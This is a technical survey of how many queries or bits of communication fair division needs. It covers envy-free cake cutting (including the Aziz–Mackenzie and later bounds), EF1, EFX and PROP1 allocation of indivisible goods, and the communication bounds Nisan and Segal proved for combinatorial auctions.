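A proportional division can still leave people envious. In Gasarch's example, Alice values her own share at 7/18 of the cake, more than a third, but she values Bob's at 1/18 and Carol's at 10/18. A division is envy-free if nobody values another person's share above their own. An envy-free division of the whole cake is always proportional, because the best of n shares that add up to 1 is worth at least 1/n.

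Ariel Procaccia proved in 2009 that finding an envy-free division among n people takes Ω(n²) queries. The adversary in the proof answers every query as if each piece's value to anyone equaled its length. After some queries to Alice, the questioner knows what certain intervals are worth to her but not how that value is spread within each one. If one of these intervals includes parts of both her share and Bob's, all its value to her might lie in Bob's part.

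Everyone can be certain of envying no one only if all n shares have the same total length and no interval straddles two shares. Each share then contains at least one whole interval, so each person must have at least n intervals. A query adds at most two intervals for one person, so each person must answer at least (n − 1)/2 queries, for a total of at least n(n − 1)/2, or 28 for eight people. *Thou Shalt Covet The Average Of Thy Neighbors' Cakes* (2021) uses a similar adversary argument to prove an Ω(n²) bound for a weaker standard, in which people compare their share only with the average of their neighbours' shares.

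This argument counts the queries needed to check a division. An envy-free division that gives each of n people a single piece always exists. Checking a proposed one takes at most n² evaluation queries, but finding one is harder.

### Three people and domination

In the early 1960s, John Selfridge and John Conway independently found an envy-free protocol for three people that uses at most five cuts. *A Deterministic Polynomial-Query Protocol for Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (Aziz, 2026) illustrates the idea with an example in which Alice cuts the cake into three pieces she values equally.

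| | First piece | Second piece | Third piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bob | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Carol | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Bob and Carol both want the third piece. Bob trims it until it is worth the same to him as the second piece, which means cutting off half if value is spread evenly within each piece. The questioner sets the trimmings aside. Carol chooses first and takes what remains of the third piece, which is worth 2.5 to her. Bob takes the second piece and Alice the first. Nobody envies anyone, but the trimmings are still unallocated.

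Alice values her own piece at 1, Carol's at 1/2 and the trimmings at 1/2. Even if Carol received all the trimmings, Alice would not envy her. Researchers say that Alice dominates Carol, meaning that Alice's advantage over Carol is at least as large as the value she places on everything still undivided. Bob can cut the trimmings into three parts that he values equally. Carol picks first, then Alice, and Bob takes the last part. Nobody ends up envying anyone, because Carol chose first, Alice chose before Bob and dominates Carol, and Bob values all three parts equally.

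With more people, repeated trimming makes the leftover smaller without using it up. The division can still finish once everyone in one group dominates everyone outside it, because the group's members can then leave with what they have while the others divide the leftover among themselves. But one person's advantage over another can be arbitrarily small, so shrinking the leftover below that advantage can take arbitrarily many rounds.

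### From a tower of exponents to n³

For this reason, the protocol that Steven Brams and Alan Taylor published in 1995 always finishes but is not bounded, meaning that no function of n limits how long it takes. Gasarch recalls that in 1990 he and two others in the field believed that no bounded protocol existed, and that the other two tried to prove it.

In 2016, Haris Aziz and Simon Mackenzie found a bounded protocol for any number of people. Their upper bound on the number of questions was a tower of six n's (n to the power of n to the power of n, and so on). A tower of only four fives has more digits than the observable universe has atoms. In 2023, Sokolov lowered the bound to roughly n^(8n²), which is still 10^800 for ten people.

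The bound then fell quickly in the autumn of 2026. In September, *Cutting Down the Tower*, by Ye and Bai, lowered it to n^O(1) · 2^n, a polynomial times 2^n. To avoid the problem of tiny advantages, their protocol shrinks the leftover only when Alice's advantage is large. If she only just prefers her piece to another, the protocol adds a little cake to the other piece so that she would accept it instead. This takes polynomially many partial divisions, but the trimming routine within each one still takes exponentially many questions.

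In October, *Exact Envy-Free Cake Cutting with Polynomial Expected Queries* (Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026) gave the first polynomial bound that holds for every set of valuations, about n^30 expected queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. Its protocol samples random points of the cake to estimate values, then checks each proposed step exactly and retries any step that fails. Every division it returns is exactly envy-free, so chance affects only the number of queries. The same month, Psomas's *Cutting a Cake For Human Consumption* described a deterministic protocol that uses 2^O(n log n) queries. It is slower than Ye and Bai's, but its description and proof fit in a few pages.

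Aziz removed the need for randomness in November with a deterministic protocol that uses O(n⁶ log n) queries. In each round, one person cuts the leftover into n pieces of equal value to them. A trimming routine shortens some pieces and gives each person one without creating envy, as Bob's trim did. This gives the cutter an advantage over someone with a shortened piece. If the cutter already dominates that person, the protocol searches for a useful advantage elsewhere, passing the new pieces around a circle of people if necessary. A second trim repairs any slight envy and shrinks the leftover until the advantage becomes a domination. There are at most n² ordered pairs of people, so the number of such rounds is limited.

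### Finding the trim with medians

Earlier protocols needed exponentially many questions because they searched through many orders of people and pieces to find a suitable trim. There are n! ways to give n pieces to n people. If the questioner knew the right assignment, they could find the trim easily. They would start with a very high estimate of the value each person will end up with and shorten every piece until nobody values it above the estimate for that person. They would then lower each person's estimate to the value that person places on what remains of their assigned piece. After n repetitions, the estimates would be correct.

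The questioner does not know the right assignment, so Aziz runs this calculation for all n! assignments at once. Different assignments need answers at different points, but if those points are rounded to a common grid, O(n³) queries per repetition are enough for all the assignments.

For every person, more than half of the assignments produce an estimate at or below the truth, so each person's median estimate is no higher than the truth. A further test either confirms that all the medians are correct or identifies someone whose median is too low. A right assignment never produces an estimate below the truth, so in the second case every assignment whose estimate for that person is at or below the median must be wrong. The questioner can then discard at least half of the assignments.

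Halving the set of n! assignments until the right one is found takes O(n log n) phases of O(n⁴) queries each, so one trim takes O(n⁵ log n) queries. The fastest version of the protocol makes O(n) main trims, for a total of O(n⁶ log n) queries. The amount of computation grows with n!, but the Robertson–Webb model counts only queries.

### The exact answer, and what is still open

This record lasted only weeks. *Tight Deterministic Bounds for Exact Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (2026) proves that the best deterministic protocol needs Θ(n³) queries. Ye and ten other researchers contributed the paper but deliberately claim no human authorship because they used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to produce it.

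The new protocol permanently settles each comparison between a person and a bundle of cake, using O(n) queries on average. There are n² such comparisons, so it uses O(n³) queries in total. The proof of the lower bound encodes a digit for each of several groups of people in tiny shifts of value, and a correct protocol must use Ω(n²) queries on a group before it can determine that group's digit. Finding an envy-free division therefore takes about n times as many queries as checking a suitable one.

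The lower bound holds even if everyone values the cake almost evenly along its length. In that case, the questioner could hand out slices of equal length without asking anything and cause hardly any envy. All n³ queries are needed only to remove the little envy that remains.

The lower and upper bounds for randomised protocols still differ. Aziz cites a proof by Alireza Farhadi and MohammadTaghi Hajiaghayi that these protocols need at least on the order of n² queries in expectation, but the best upper bound is the deterministic protocol's n³.

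A huge upper bound may only mean that nobody has found a good method yet. For a decade, the best known upper bound made dividing a cake fairly look hopeless for more than a handful of people, but Procaccia's lower bound of n² was far closer to the number of questions actually needed.

### When everyone needs a single piece

These protocols can leave a person with many small, scattered pieces, which don't help someone who needs an unbroken hour in a laboratory. Topological proofs from 1980 show that there is always an envy-free division that gives each person one connected piece. But in 2008 Walter Stromquist proved that for three or more people, no protocol can always find such a division with finitely many Robertson–Webb queries, even if the number of queries can depend on the valuations.

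In *The Query Complexity of Cake Cutting*, Brânzei and Nisan (2017) describe the hard cases behind this proof. With three people, Alice's two favorite pieces, which she likes equally, are the first and second. Bob's are the second and third, and Carol's are the third and first. Moving a cut breaks these ties and leaves two people wanting the same piece, so the cuts must be exactly right. An adversary can keep answering so that the right cuts lie somewhere the questioner has not yet asked about.

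Finitely many queries are enough if the division may leave a small amount of envy. A division is ε-envy-free if nobody values another person's piece at more than ε above their own. For three people, Brânzei and Nisan prove that Θ(log(1/ε)) queries are necessary and sufficient. A well-chosen query narrows the search by a constant factor, and the adversary can prevent any query from narrowing it by more. For any number of people, O(n/ε) queries are enough. Each person marks the cake into pieces of very small value, and an algorithm computes the division from the marks.

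Brânzei and Nisan conjectured that four people would need on the order of 1/ε queries. *Envy-Free Cake-Cutting for Four Agents* disproved this with a protocol that uses only a power of log(1/ε) queries. In November 2026, Mackenzie and Suzuki's *Nearly Settling the Complexity of Connected ε-Envy-Free Cake Cutting* determined, for each fixed number of people except six, whether so few queries can be enough.

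| Number of people | Queries that suffice | Queries that are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or 4 | O(log(1/ε)) | Ω(log(1/ε)) |
| 5 | O((log(1/ε))²) | Ω(log(1/ε)) |
| 6 | O(1/ε) | Ω(log(1/ε)) |
| 7 or more | O(1/ε) | Ω(ε^(−1/3)) |

The five-person protocol reserves two pieces for two people who like them best. It then searches a two-dimensional family of divisions, halving the search region at each step, until the other three people can each have a different piece with little envy.

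As the tolerance ε shrinks, the lower bound for seven people grows faster than the upper bound for five, but it is larger only when ε is very small. Ignoring constants, at ε = 10^(−6) the upper bound for five people is about 400 queries and the lower bound for seven is 100. At ε = 10^(−15), they are about 2,500 and 100,000. The efficient protocols assume that more cake is never worse. *Envy-Free Cake-Cutting for Four Agents* proves that if people may prefer a smaller piece to a larger one that contains it, even four people must exchange a number of bits polynomial in 1/ε.

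### A path hidden in the cake

The proof of the lower bound for seven people starts from a puzzle about a hidden path. The path runs through N layers of N points each and visits one point per layer. Probing a point reveals either its neighbours on the path or that the path does not go through it. The questioner knows where the path starts and has to find where it ends.

Following the path step by step takes N − 1 probes, and no deterministic method does better in the worst case. If the questioner jumps ahead, an adversary can say that the path misses the chosen point. After fewer than N − 1 probes, at least two points in the last layer are still possible.

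Mackenzie and Suzuki turn the path into two curves in a square. Each curve joins a different pair of opposite corners, so the curves must cross, and they are drawn to cross only at a place that identifies the end of the path. Mackenzie and Suzuki then construct valuations for seven people in which one cut marks a position on the first curve and another marks a position on the second. A division can be nearly envy-free only if these two positions almost coincide, so anyone who finds such a division can use it to identify the end of the path.

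Even an exact answer to a cut query reveals little about the path, because the construction makes each answer depend on only a few of the path's points. A protocol with Q queries therefore solves the puzzle with at most a constant times Q probes, so Q must be at least proportional to N. The curves take about N³ steps, and telling the true crossing from a near miss requires a tolerance ε of about 1/N³. This makes N about ε^(−1/3), so the number of queries must be at least proportional to ε^(−1/3). The same bound holds for randomised protocols that succeed with probability at least 2/3.

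### How the demand changes the cost

The number of questions depends as much on the definition of fairness as on the number of people. If some of the cake can be left over, an envy-free division takes no questions, because nobody envies anybody if everyone gets nothing. For three people who each want a single piece, no finite number of questions guarantees an envy-free division, but a logarithmic number is enough if a little envy is allowed.

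Mehra and Psomas found a particularly sharp increase in the number of queries needed when a fairness condition is tightened. Suppose ten people want a proportional division in which everyone also values their own share plus any one other share at 1/9 of the cake or more. O(n³) queries are enough, because every envy-free division of the whole cake meets this condition. If the minimum is 1/5, no bounded protocol exists, even though a suitable division always exists.

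The stricter condition takes so many queries because a protocol for it could also solve exact division, which means cutting a cake into pieces whose values to several people match prescribed numbers. Robertson and Webb had shown that no bounded protocol can do this, even for two people who want two parts that they both value at exactly 1/2. Brânzei and Nisan show that Θ(log(1/ε)) queries and two cuts are enough if the two people accept an error of ε. Reducing the permitted error from one in a thousand to one in a million about doubles the number of queries.

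## How many questions does it take to share out indivisible goods?

An inheritance often includes indivisible goods, such as a piano. If two heirs both want the piano and there is nothing else to share, the one who doesn't get it envies the other. Envy-free allocations therefore don't always exist, so researchers study weaker standards that n people sharing m goods can always meet.

The number of goods can be large. *Fairly Allocating Many Goods with Few Queries* (Oh, Procaccia and Suksompong, 2018) mentions ten siblings who used the fair-division website Spliddit to share about 1,400 goods. They prepared a spreadsheet of each person's value for every item, about 14,000 values in all.

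### Two ways to relax envy-freeness

An allocation is envy-free up to one good (EF1) if, whenever one person envies another, hypothetically removing some single good from the other's bundle would end the envy. It is envy-free up to any good (EFX) if the envy would end no matter which good were removed, even the least valuable.

Suppose Alice and Bob both value a painting at 7, a piano at 3, a desk at 2 and a lamp at 1. The total is 13, so no split is equal and one of them will always envy the other.

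| Alice gets | Bob gets | EF1? | EFX? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painting, piano, desk (12) | Lamp (1) | No: without the painting, Alice still has 5 | No |
| Painting, lamp (8) | Piano, desk (5) | Yes: without the painting, Alice has 1 | No: without the lamp, Alice still has 7 |
| Painting (7) | Piano, desk, lamp (6) | Yes | Yes: without the painting, Alice has nothing |

These valuations are additive, so a bundle is worth the sum of its goods' values, and m numbers, one per good, fully describe a person's preferences. A valuation v is submodular if it has diminishing returns, meaning that v(S ∪ {x}) − v(S) ≥ v(T ∪ {x}) − v(T) whenever bundle T contains bundle S and good x is outside T. For example, a lamp might add less to a bundle that already includes another lamp. Every additive valuation is submodular, but describing a submodular one can take a separate number for every bundle.

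### Thirteen comparisons for 1,400 goods

An EF1 allocation always exists as long as extra goods never make a bundle worse. In 2004, Richard Lipton and colleagues published a method that hands out the goods one at a time, each to a person whom nobody envies. If everyone is envied, some people form a circle in which each envies the next, and each takes the bundle of the person they envy. Oh and colleagues show that this method takes O(nm) value queries, which is no better than filling in the spreadsheet.

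Dividing goods between two people takes far fewer questions. In Oh and colleagues' adaptation of cut-and-choose, the questioner lines up the goods in any order and searches for a pivotal good that separates the rest into two sides. Whichever side the pivotal good joins becomes at least as valuable to Alice as the other. The questioner adds it to the side Alice values less without it. Bob then takes the side he prefers, and Alice gets the other.

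Bob doesn't envy Alice because he chose his side. If Alice gets the side with the pivotal good, she doesn't envy Bob either. If she gets the other side, removing the pivotal good from Bob's side leaves goods that she values no more than her own. The allocation is therefore EF1 in both cases.

Suppose the order is lamp, painting, piano, desk. Alice prefers the lamp and painting to the piano and desk, so the pivotal good is the lamp or the painting. She also prefers the other three goods to the lamp, so the pivotal good is the painting. She values the lamp less than the piano and desk together, so the painting joins the lamp. The resulting split, shown in the second row of the table, is EF1 but not EFX.

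Each comparison halves the number of candidates. With 1,400 goods, it takes 11 comparisons to find the pivotal good and one more to decide which side it joins, and Bob's choice is the thirteenth question. The method requires only that extra goods never make a bundle worse, so valuations need not be additive or even submodular.

The number of questions must grow with log m. Suppose Alice and Bob both value the same two goods at 1 each and everything else at 0. An EF1 allocation must put these two goods in different bundles. When the questioner asks what a bundle is worth, an adversary says 2 if it contains at least half of the goods that might still be valuable, and 0 otherwise. Each answer leaves at least half of these candidates. After nine value queries about 1,400 goods, at least three candidates remain. Any allocation puts two of them in the same bundle, and the adversary can make those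 the valuable ones, so at least ten value queries are necessary. Since two value queries can replace one comparison, the number of comparisons must also grow at least in proportion to log m.

### More than three people

Oh and colleagues also adapted Selfridge and Conway's cake-cutting protocol into a method for three people with additive valuations that needs O(log m) value queries. *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods with Comparison-Based Queries* (Bu, Li and colleagues, 2024) achieved the same bound with comparisons alone. Whether O(log m) questions are enough for four people remained open until November 2026, when *Logarithmic Comparison-Query Complexity for EF1 Allocations* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave a method for any number n of people with additive valuations. It uses O(n^8 log m) comparisons, which matches the lower bound's dependence on m for any fixed n.

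Lin and colleagues explain their method for chores, where people prefer smaller burdens, and then adapt it to goods. The questioner first sets aside a limited number of heavy chores to hand out at the end, then divides the rest into n − 1 bundles that everyone considers roughly balanced and adds an empty bundle. At first everyone prefers the empty bundle. The questioner moves chores into it from the ends of the other bundles until nobody prefers it. A topological theorem guarantees that some way of moving the chores gives an EF1 allocation just before or just after the last move.

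There are up to m^(n−1) combinations of places to stop. To search them quickly, the questioner groups neighbouring chores into blocks and asks people to compare only bundles that end at a block boundary, so most chores never come up in a question on their own. Each round of questions rules out more than a quarter of the remaining combinations, so the number of rounds grows only with log m.

In the same month, *Computing EF1 Allocations with Few Value Queries* (Dupré la Tour and Igarashi, 2026) presented a simpler method that uses O(n^5 log² m) value queries. The method first treats the goods as divisible and gives each of n bundles an equal share of every good, so each person values all the bundles equally. The questioner then repeatedly splits the goods into smaller blocks, asks what each new block is worth, and adjusts the shares while keeping the bundles equal in value to each person.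 Solving linear equations allows the questioner to assign most blocks whole, each to a single bundle, without ever asking about the goods inside them.

At the end, at most n(n − 1) goods are still split between bundles. With four people and a million goods, at most 12 goods are split after at most 1,924 value queries, whereas learning every value would take four million. The questioner removes the split goods from the bundles and hands them out one at a time by Lipton's method. If the result fails a test for EF1, one of the split goods must be fairly valuable to someone who is still envious. The questioner adds that good to a list of goods to hand out individually and tries again. The growing value of this list limits the number of failures to O(n² log m).

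Neither bound helps the ten siblings. Ignoring constants, n^5 log² m is about 10 million for them and n^8 log m is about a billion, while their spreadsheet has only 14,000 values. For ten people, the value-query bound is smaller than a full spreadsheet only once there are about five million goods. Researchers can reach such numbers when they approximate a cake by many tiny slices. Lin and colleagues also note that more than 95% of the cases on Spliddit involved at most three people, for whom the older methods work well.

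### Easy to find, hard to check

Checking whether an existing allocation is EF1 can take far more questions than finding a new EF1 allocation. Lin and colleagues prove that checking an allocation of m goods between two people can take at least m − 2 comparisons, even if both people have the same additive valuation. Two heirs who doubt a lawyer's split of 1,400 goods may therefore need at least 1,398 comparisons to check it, although they could find an EF1 split of their own with 13.

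The proof uses an allocation that narrowly fails EF1. Suppose Alice has one good worth 8.95 and Bob has ten goods worth 1 each. Removing any one of Bob's goods leaves him with 9, so the allocation is not EF1. But if one of his goods were worth 1.05 and the others slightly less than 1, with the same total, removing that good would leave 8.95 and the allocation would be EF1. If the questioner has made fewer than nine comparisons, an adversary can make such a change without altering any answer, because each comparison fixes only one combination of the ten values and keeping the total at 10 fixes one more.

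A questioner searching for an allocation can avoid such borderline cases. In the search along a line, the comparisons that locate the pivotal good also show that removing it ends any envy Alice might feel, so the questioner never has to check the allocation afterwards. Someone who receives a finished allocation doesn't know which good to remove, and must rule out every one to show that the allocation fails. If the proposer names the right good in each bundle, one comparison for each ordered pair of people is enough to confirm the allocation.

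Checking whether an allocation is EF1 can even be impossible. *Witness-Certified Fair Division with Comparison Queries* (Yamagata and Sumita, 2026) considers people who may answer either way when they value two bundles equally. Suppose Alice has a ring, Bob has two coins, and Alice values all three items equally. This allocation is EF1. However, if Alice always answers ties in favour of the coins, she gives the same answers as she would if she valued the ring slightly less than either coin, and then the allocation would not be EF1. Because her answers are the same in both cases, no number of comparisons can show that the allocation is EF1.

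Yamagata and Sumita's method therefore tracks a witness for each bundle, a good whose removal is known to end all envy of that bundle. For people with identical valuations, it joins goods into pairs, pairs into fours and so on, until there are at most 2n blocks to share out. It then splits the blocks again, one level at a time. When a witness block splits in two, removing both halves would still end the envy, and moving at most one item out of each bundle restores a single witness. The method takes O(n log n · log(m/n)) comparisons, within a factor of log n of the lower bound.

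### Why EFX takes so many more questions

Finding an EFX allocation requires a number of value queries proportional to m, even for two people with the same additive valuation. Oh and colleagues prove that at least (m − 1)/2 queries are needed when m is odd, which is 700 for 1,401 goods. Their adversary answers every query as if each good were worth exactly 1. The questioner then has to give one person 700 goods and the other 701, because a less even split would not be EFX if every good really were worth 1.

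Suppose the 701 goods are worth 701 in total. If one of them is worth less than 1, removing it leaves goods worth more than 700, and the allocation is not EFX. The allocation can therefore be EFX only if all 701 goods are worth exactly 1. With 699 queries and the known total, the questioner has at most 700 equations for 701 unknown values, so the adversary can still change some of them. Since m value queries reveal an entire additive valuation, finding an EFX allocation takes at least about half as many questions as learning the whole valuation.

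With submodular valuations, the number of value queries becomes exponential in m. In *Almost Envy-Freeness with General Valuations*, Plaut and Roughgarden (2017) prove this for two people with identical valuations, for whom an EFX allocation always exists. Their proof starts from local search, a problem in which each point in a network has a hidden height, a query reveals one point's height, and the goal is to find a point at least as high as all its neighbours.

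With five goods, the network has ten points, one for each pair of goods, and two points are neighbours if their pairs have no good in common. Plaut and Roughgarden turn the heights into a valuation in which a single good is worth 2, a pair is worth between 3 and 4, and any set of three or more goods is worth 4. Pairs at higher points are worth more. The valuation is submodular, since the first good adds 2, the second between 1 and 2, the third less than 1, and any further good nothing.

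An EFX allocation must give one person two goods and the other three. If one person had only a single good, the other could lose a good and still have a bundle worth 4, which is more than the single good is worth. In a split of two and three, removing one good from the larger bundle leaves a pair that shares no goods with the smaller bundle. The three pairs that can be left this way are the smaller bundle's neighbours in the network. EFX requires the smaller bundle to be worth at least as much as each of them, so the smaller bundle is a peak. Any method of finding an EFX allocation therefore finds a peak without extra queries.

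The same construction works for any odd number of goods, and finding a peak in the larger networks is hard. An adversary can keep reporting greater heights, so a peak could always lie among the points not yet queried. To narrow the search, the questioner has to query enough points to split the network into separate parts, which takes exponentially many queries in these networks. The proof shows that at least about 8,000 value queries are needed for 21 goods and about 3 billion for 41. Randomised methods also need exponentially many. By contrast, the search along a line finds an EF1 allocation for two people with submodular valuations and 41 goods in eight comparisons.

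With more people, an EFX allocation may not exist. Yamagata and Sumita report that researchers found counterexamples for submodular valuations in 2026, and that it is still unknown whether an EFX allocation always exists for additive valuations.

### When people can send any message

These bounds might only reflect the narrow kinds of question allowed. In *Communication Complexity of Discrete Fair Division*, Plaut and Roughgarden (2017) allow any messages and count the bits exchanged. The task is to find an envy-free or proportional allocation, or to show that none exists. They also consider approximate versions, in which each person must value their own bundle at no less than c times any other bundle (for envy-freeness) or c/n of the total (for proportionality). For two people and deterministic protocols, the table shows the values of c above 0 for which the number of bits is polynomial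 in m. For all other positive values of c, the number of bits is exponential.

| Valuations | Envy-free | Proportional |
|---|---|---|
| Submodular | c < 1 | c ≤ 1 |
| Subadditive (two bundles together are worth at most the sum of their values) | c ≤ 1/2 | c ≤ 2/3 |
| General (extra goods never make a bundle worse) | None | None |

With three or more people, both tasks take exponentially many bits for every c above 0, even with submodular valuations and randomised protocols.

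The efficient protocols for two people start with cut-and-choose. If Alice can find a split in which she would accept either side, she names it and Bob chooses. Otherwise, she lists her minimal bundles, which are those she would accept but would reject if they lost any good. Bob then looks for one that leaves him with an acceptable remainder. For envy-freeness with c = 1/2 and subadditive valuations, the list contains only one bundle, a single good that Alice values more than all the others together.

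A polynomial number of bits can still be impractical. For envy-freeness with submodular valuations and m goods, Plaut and Roughgarden show that Alice has at most 2(m + 1)^(8/(1−c)) minimal bundles. At c = 0.9 the exponent is 80, so for 100 goods this bound is far larger than 2^100, the total number of bundles.

Randomness helps two people find an exactly envy-free allocation. If either person is indifferent between the two sides of some split, that person can propose it and let the other choose a side. Otherwise, each person prefers one side of every split, and an envy-free allocation exists unless they prefer the same side every time. They therefore need to check whether their lists of 2^(m−1) preferences, one for each split of the m goods, are identical. Shared coin tosses let them do this with only a polynomial number of bits.

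These methods rely on there being only two people, so that whatever one leaves goes to the other. With three people, if Alice cuts three bundles she finds acceptable, Bob and Carol may both insist on the same one. EF1 does not take exponentially many questions, because an EF1 allocation always exists and the questioner can build it one good at a time. Even with general valuations, Lipton's method takes only O(n²m) comparisons, and so O(n²m) bits.

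### Proportionality up to one good

Proportionality has a similar relaxation. An allocation is proportional up to one good (PROP1) if each person would consider their bundle worth at least 1/n of the total after adding at most one good to it. With additive valuations, every EF1 allocation is also PROP1.

Feige's *Low communication protocols for fair allocation of indivisible goods* (2024) shows that people with additive valuations can find a PROP1 allocation with an expected O(n log m) bits, or O(log m) per person on average, if they share random coin tosses. A deterministic version takes O(n log n · log m) bits. Lin and colleagues report that Feige also proved a lower bound of Ω(n log(m/n)) bits, which holds even for randomised protocols and even when everyone values the same goods at 1 and the rest at 0. The randomised protocol is therefore within a constant factor of the best possible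 when m is much larger than n, for example at least n².

So few bits can be enough because some acceptable allocations have short descriptions. Writing down an arbitrary allocation of 1,400 goods to ten people takes about 4,650 bits. But if the goods are in a line, there is always a PROP1 allocation, and even an EF1 one, in which each person gets a run of neighbouring goods. Describing it takes 98 bits, enough to specify nine cut points and the order of the people. For EFX, allowing arbitrary messages doesn't help nearly as much. Feige proves that Ω(m) bits are needed just to guarantee each person the minimum value they could get in an allocation they consider EFX, even if every good has one of only two values.

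PROP1 can be a very weak guarantee when one good is worth a lot. In the example with four goods, Alice could take everything, because adding the painting to Bob's empty bundle would bring him to 7 of the 13. Feige's protocols rule this out by also guaranteeing each person at least n/(2n − 1) of their maximin share, the most they could be sure of if they divided the goods into n bundles and received the worst one. Bob's maximin share is 6, so he would get goods worth at least 4.

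## Why can choosing the best allocation of bundles take exponentially many bits?

A division of goods can aim for the greatest total value, the sum of what each person's bundle is worth to them, instead of preventing envy. Combinatorial auctions, in which people bid for bundles rather than single items, usually have this aim. Governments use them to sell radio licences, since a licence for one region may be worth more to a phone company that also gets the region next door.

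With L items there are 2^L − 1 bundles, or more than a billion for 30 items, so nobody can state a value for each one. An auctioneer can sometimes manage with very few of these values, as with the collector who wanted a complete set. But Nisan and Segal (2006) prove in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* that, in the worst case, finding the best allocation takes at least as much communication as describing one person's valuation in full, whatever form the questions take.

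### A proof with mirrored preferences

Suppose Alice and Bob run workshops and want to divide four machines between them. Alice has a job worth 1 to her. Any three machines are enough to do it and one machine never is, but only Alice knows which of the six pairs are enough. She therefore has one of 2^6 = 64 possible valuations. Bob has a similar job and his own list of pairs. The highest total value is 2 if some split lets both do their jobs, and 1 otherwise.

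For any even number of items L, the same family contains every valuation that is 0 for bundles of fewer than L/2 items, 1 for bundles of more than L/2, and either 0 or 1 for each bundle of exactly L/2. There are C(L, L/2) ways to choose L/2 items from L, so the family has 2^C(L, L/2) valuations.

Each valuation v has a dual, v*, which is also in the family. The dual values a bundle at 1 minus v's value for the remaining items, so Bob with v* can do his job with a bundle exactly when Alice with v could not do hers with the remaining items. If Alice has v and receives bundle S, and Bob has v* and receives the rest, their total value is v(S) + (1 − v(S)) = 1, so every split is equally good.

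The matched pairs form a fooling set. Take two different valuations v and w, labeled so that v(S) = 1 and w(S) = 0 for some bundle S. Suppose a protocol produces the same messages for the pair (v, v*) as for the pair (w, w*). As with the lists of films, it must then produce the same messages for the mixed pairs (v, w*) and (w, v*), and so choose the same split for all four. Let T be Alice's share in that split.

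For the pair (v, w*), giving Alice S produces a total of 2. Giving her T produces v(T) + 1 − w(T), so T is optimal only if v(T) = 1 and w(T) = 0. But then, for the pair (w, v*), giving her T produces w(T) + 1 − v(T) = 0, while giving her everything would produce 1. The protocol is therefore wrong for one of the mixed pairs.

Each of the 2^C(L, L/2) matched pairs therefore needs its own sequence of messages, so the protocol needs at least C(L, L/2) bits. That is 6 bits for four items and 184,756 for 20. For 40 items it is about 138 billion, which Nisan and Segal calculate would take 164 years of continuous typing. The bound is almost exact for this family, because with 20 items Alice can send one bit for each bundle of ten and Bob can reply with the best split in 20 more bits.

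Randomised protocols also need a number of bits proportional to C(L, L/2), which grows exponentially with L, because finding out whether some split satisfies both people is the disjointness problem with half-size bundles in place of films.

### Why the best allocation comes with prices

Suppose the only item is a piano, and an auctioneer has established from Alice's and Bob's messages that Alice should have it. Those messages must have ruled out every case in which Bob values the piano more than she does. There must therefore be some price, say $600, that is at most Alice's value and at least Bob's. At that price, Alice is willing to buy the piano and Bob has no reason to.

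Nisan and Segal prove that any messages that establish the best allocation of bundles also let an outsider work out supporting prices, which may differ from person to person and from bundle to bundle. At these prices, no one would prefer a different bundle to the one assigned to them, and no other allocation would bring the seller more money.

To construct the prices, the outsider considers every valuation with which Alice would have sent the same messages. The outsider sets her price for the chosen allocation to zero, and her price for each alternative to the largest gain over the chosen allocation that any of those valuations would give her. Alice's true valuation is one of them, so the value she would gain by switching is never more than the price she would pay. The outsider sets everyone else's prices in the same way.

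If the prices for some alternative added up to more than zero, some combination of possible valuations would make that alternative better than the chosen allocation. That combination would have produced the same messages, so the protocol would have chosen wrongly. The prices therefore add up to zero or less for every alternative, so the seller can't do better than the chosen allocation.

For a matched pair, Alice's prices must equal her own values. Any list of values in which adding items never lowers a bundle's value is therefore the only possible price list for some pair of people. If messages may contain exact real numbers, finding the best allocation requires sending at least 2^L − 1 of those numbers, as many as it takes to describe Alice's whole valuation.

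The theorem makes precise part of a 1945 argument by the economist Friedrich Hayek. He argued that a central planner could never collect all the knowledge dispersed among individuals, and that prices condense the part people need to coordinate their plans. Nisan and Segal show that prices are unavoidable even if everyone is honest and nobody intends to run a market. But prices save communication only if there are few of them. One price per good is enough in the classical model, where goods are divisible and preferences are convex (roughly, people like mixtures at least as much as extremes). With indivisible items, every bundle may need its own price.

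### Budget sets for other goals

Many social goals don't involve adding up values. *The communication requirements of social choice rules and supporting budget sets* (Segal, 2007) extends the price theorem to some of these goals by replacing prices with budget sets. A budget set is a set of options offered to one person, such as everything they can afford. Budget sets support an outcome if nobody prefers anything in their own set to that outcome.

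For example, a matching of doctors to hospitals is stable if no doctor and hospital both prefer each other to what they have. To prove that a matching is stable, it is enough to put each doctor–hospital pair outside the matching in the budget set of either the doctor or the hospital, who then confirms that they don't prefer it to what they have.

Segal proves that every protocol must reveal supporting budget sets exactly when the goal is intersection monotonic. Suppose each person has a set of possible preferences, and option x is acceptable for every combination of them. Each person then has a list of options that are no better than x under all of their possible preferences. The goal is intersection monotonic if, in every such case, x is still acceptable under any new preferences for which no option on a person's list is better for that person than x. Stable matching, envy-freeness and Pareto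 efficiency (no alternative is better for everyone) are all intersection monotonic.

One rule that fails is that Alice's family may always go to restaurant Y or Z, but may go to X only if it isn't her least favourite of the three. Alice can approve X by saying only that it isn't her least favourite. Nobody learns whether she prefers it to Y or to Z, so her answer doesn't provide a budget set that would justify the choice.

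The budget sets needed for stable matching are much easier to communicate than a price for every bundle. In the Gale–Shapley procedure, doctors apply to hospitals in order of preference, and each hospital provisionally keeps its best applicants. When hospitals have several posts and regard doctors as substitutes, this procedure finds a stable matching with exponentially less communication than reporting full preferences would take.

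### What a good approximation costs

An auctioneer can always sell everything as one bundle to the highest bidder. With n people, this achieves at least 1/n of the best possible total, because that total is a sum of n values, none of which exceeds the winning bid. For two people, this guarantees half of the best total, and guaranteeing more takes at least C(L, L/2) bits. This follows from the proof above, where every total is 0, 1 or 2, so an allocation worth more than half of 2 must be worth 2.

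Nisan and Segal show that, for n people and L items, guaranteeing more than 1/n of the maximum total value takes at least 0.69 × e^(L/(2n²))/n² bits. For three people, this bound is about 340 million bits with 400 items but less than one bit with 40. Roughgarden uses a multi-party version of the disjointness problem to derive a bound of the same exponential form that also covers randomised protocols.

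Restricting preferences helps much more. The table shows the share of the highest possible total value that a protocol can guarantee using a number of bits polynomial in the numbers of items and people. In an XOS valuation, a person has several ways of using a bundle, each giving every item a fixed value, and the bundle is worth the sum of its items' values under the best use. With gross substitutes, raising the price of one item never makes a person give up another whose price has stayed the same.

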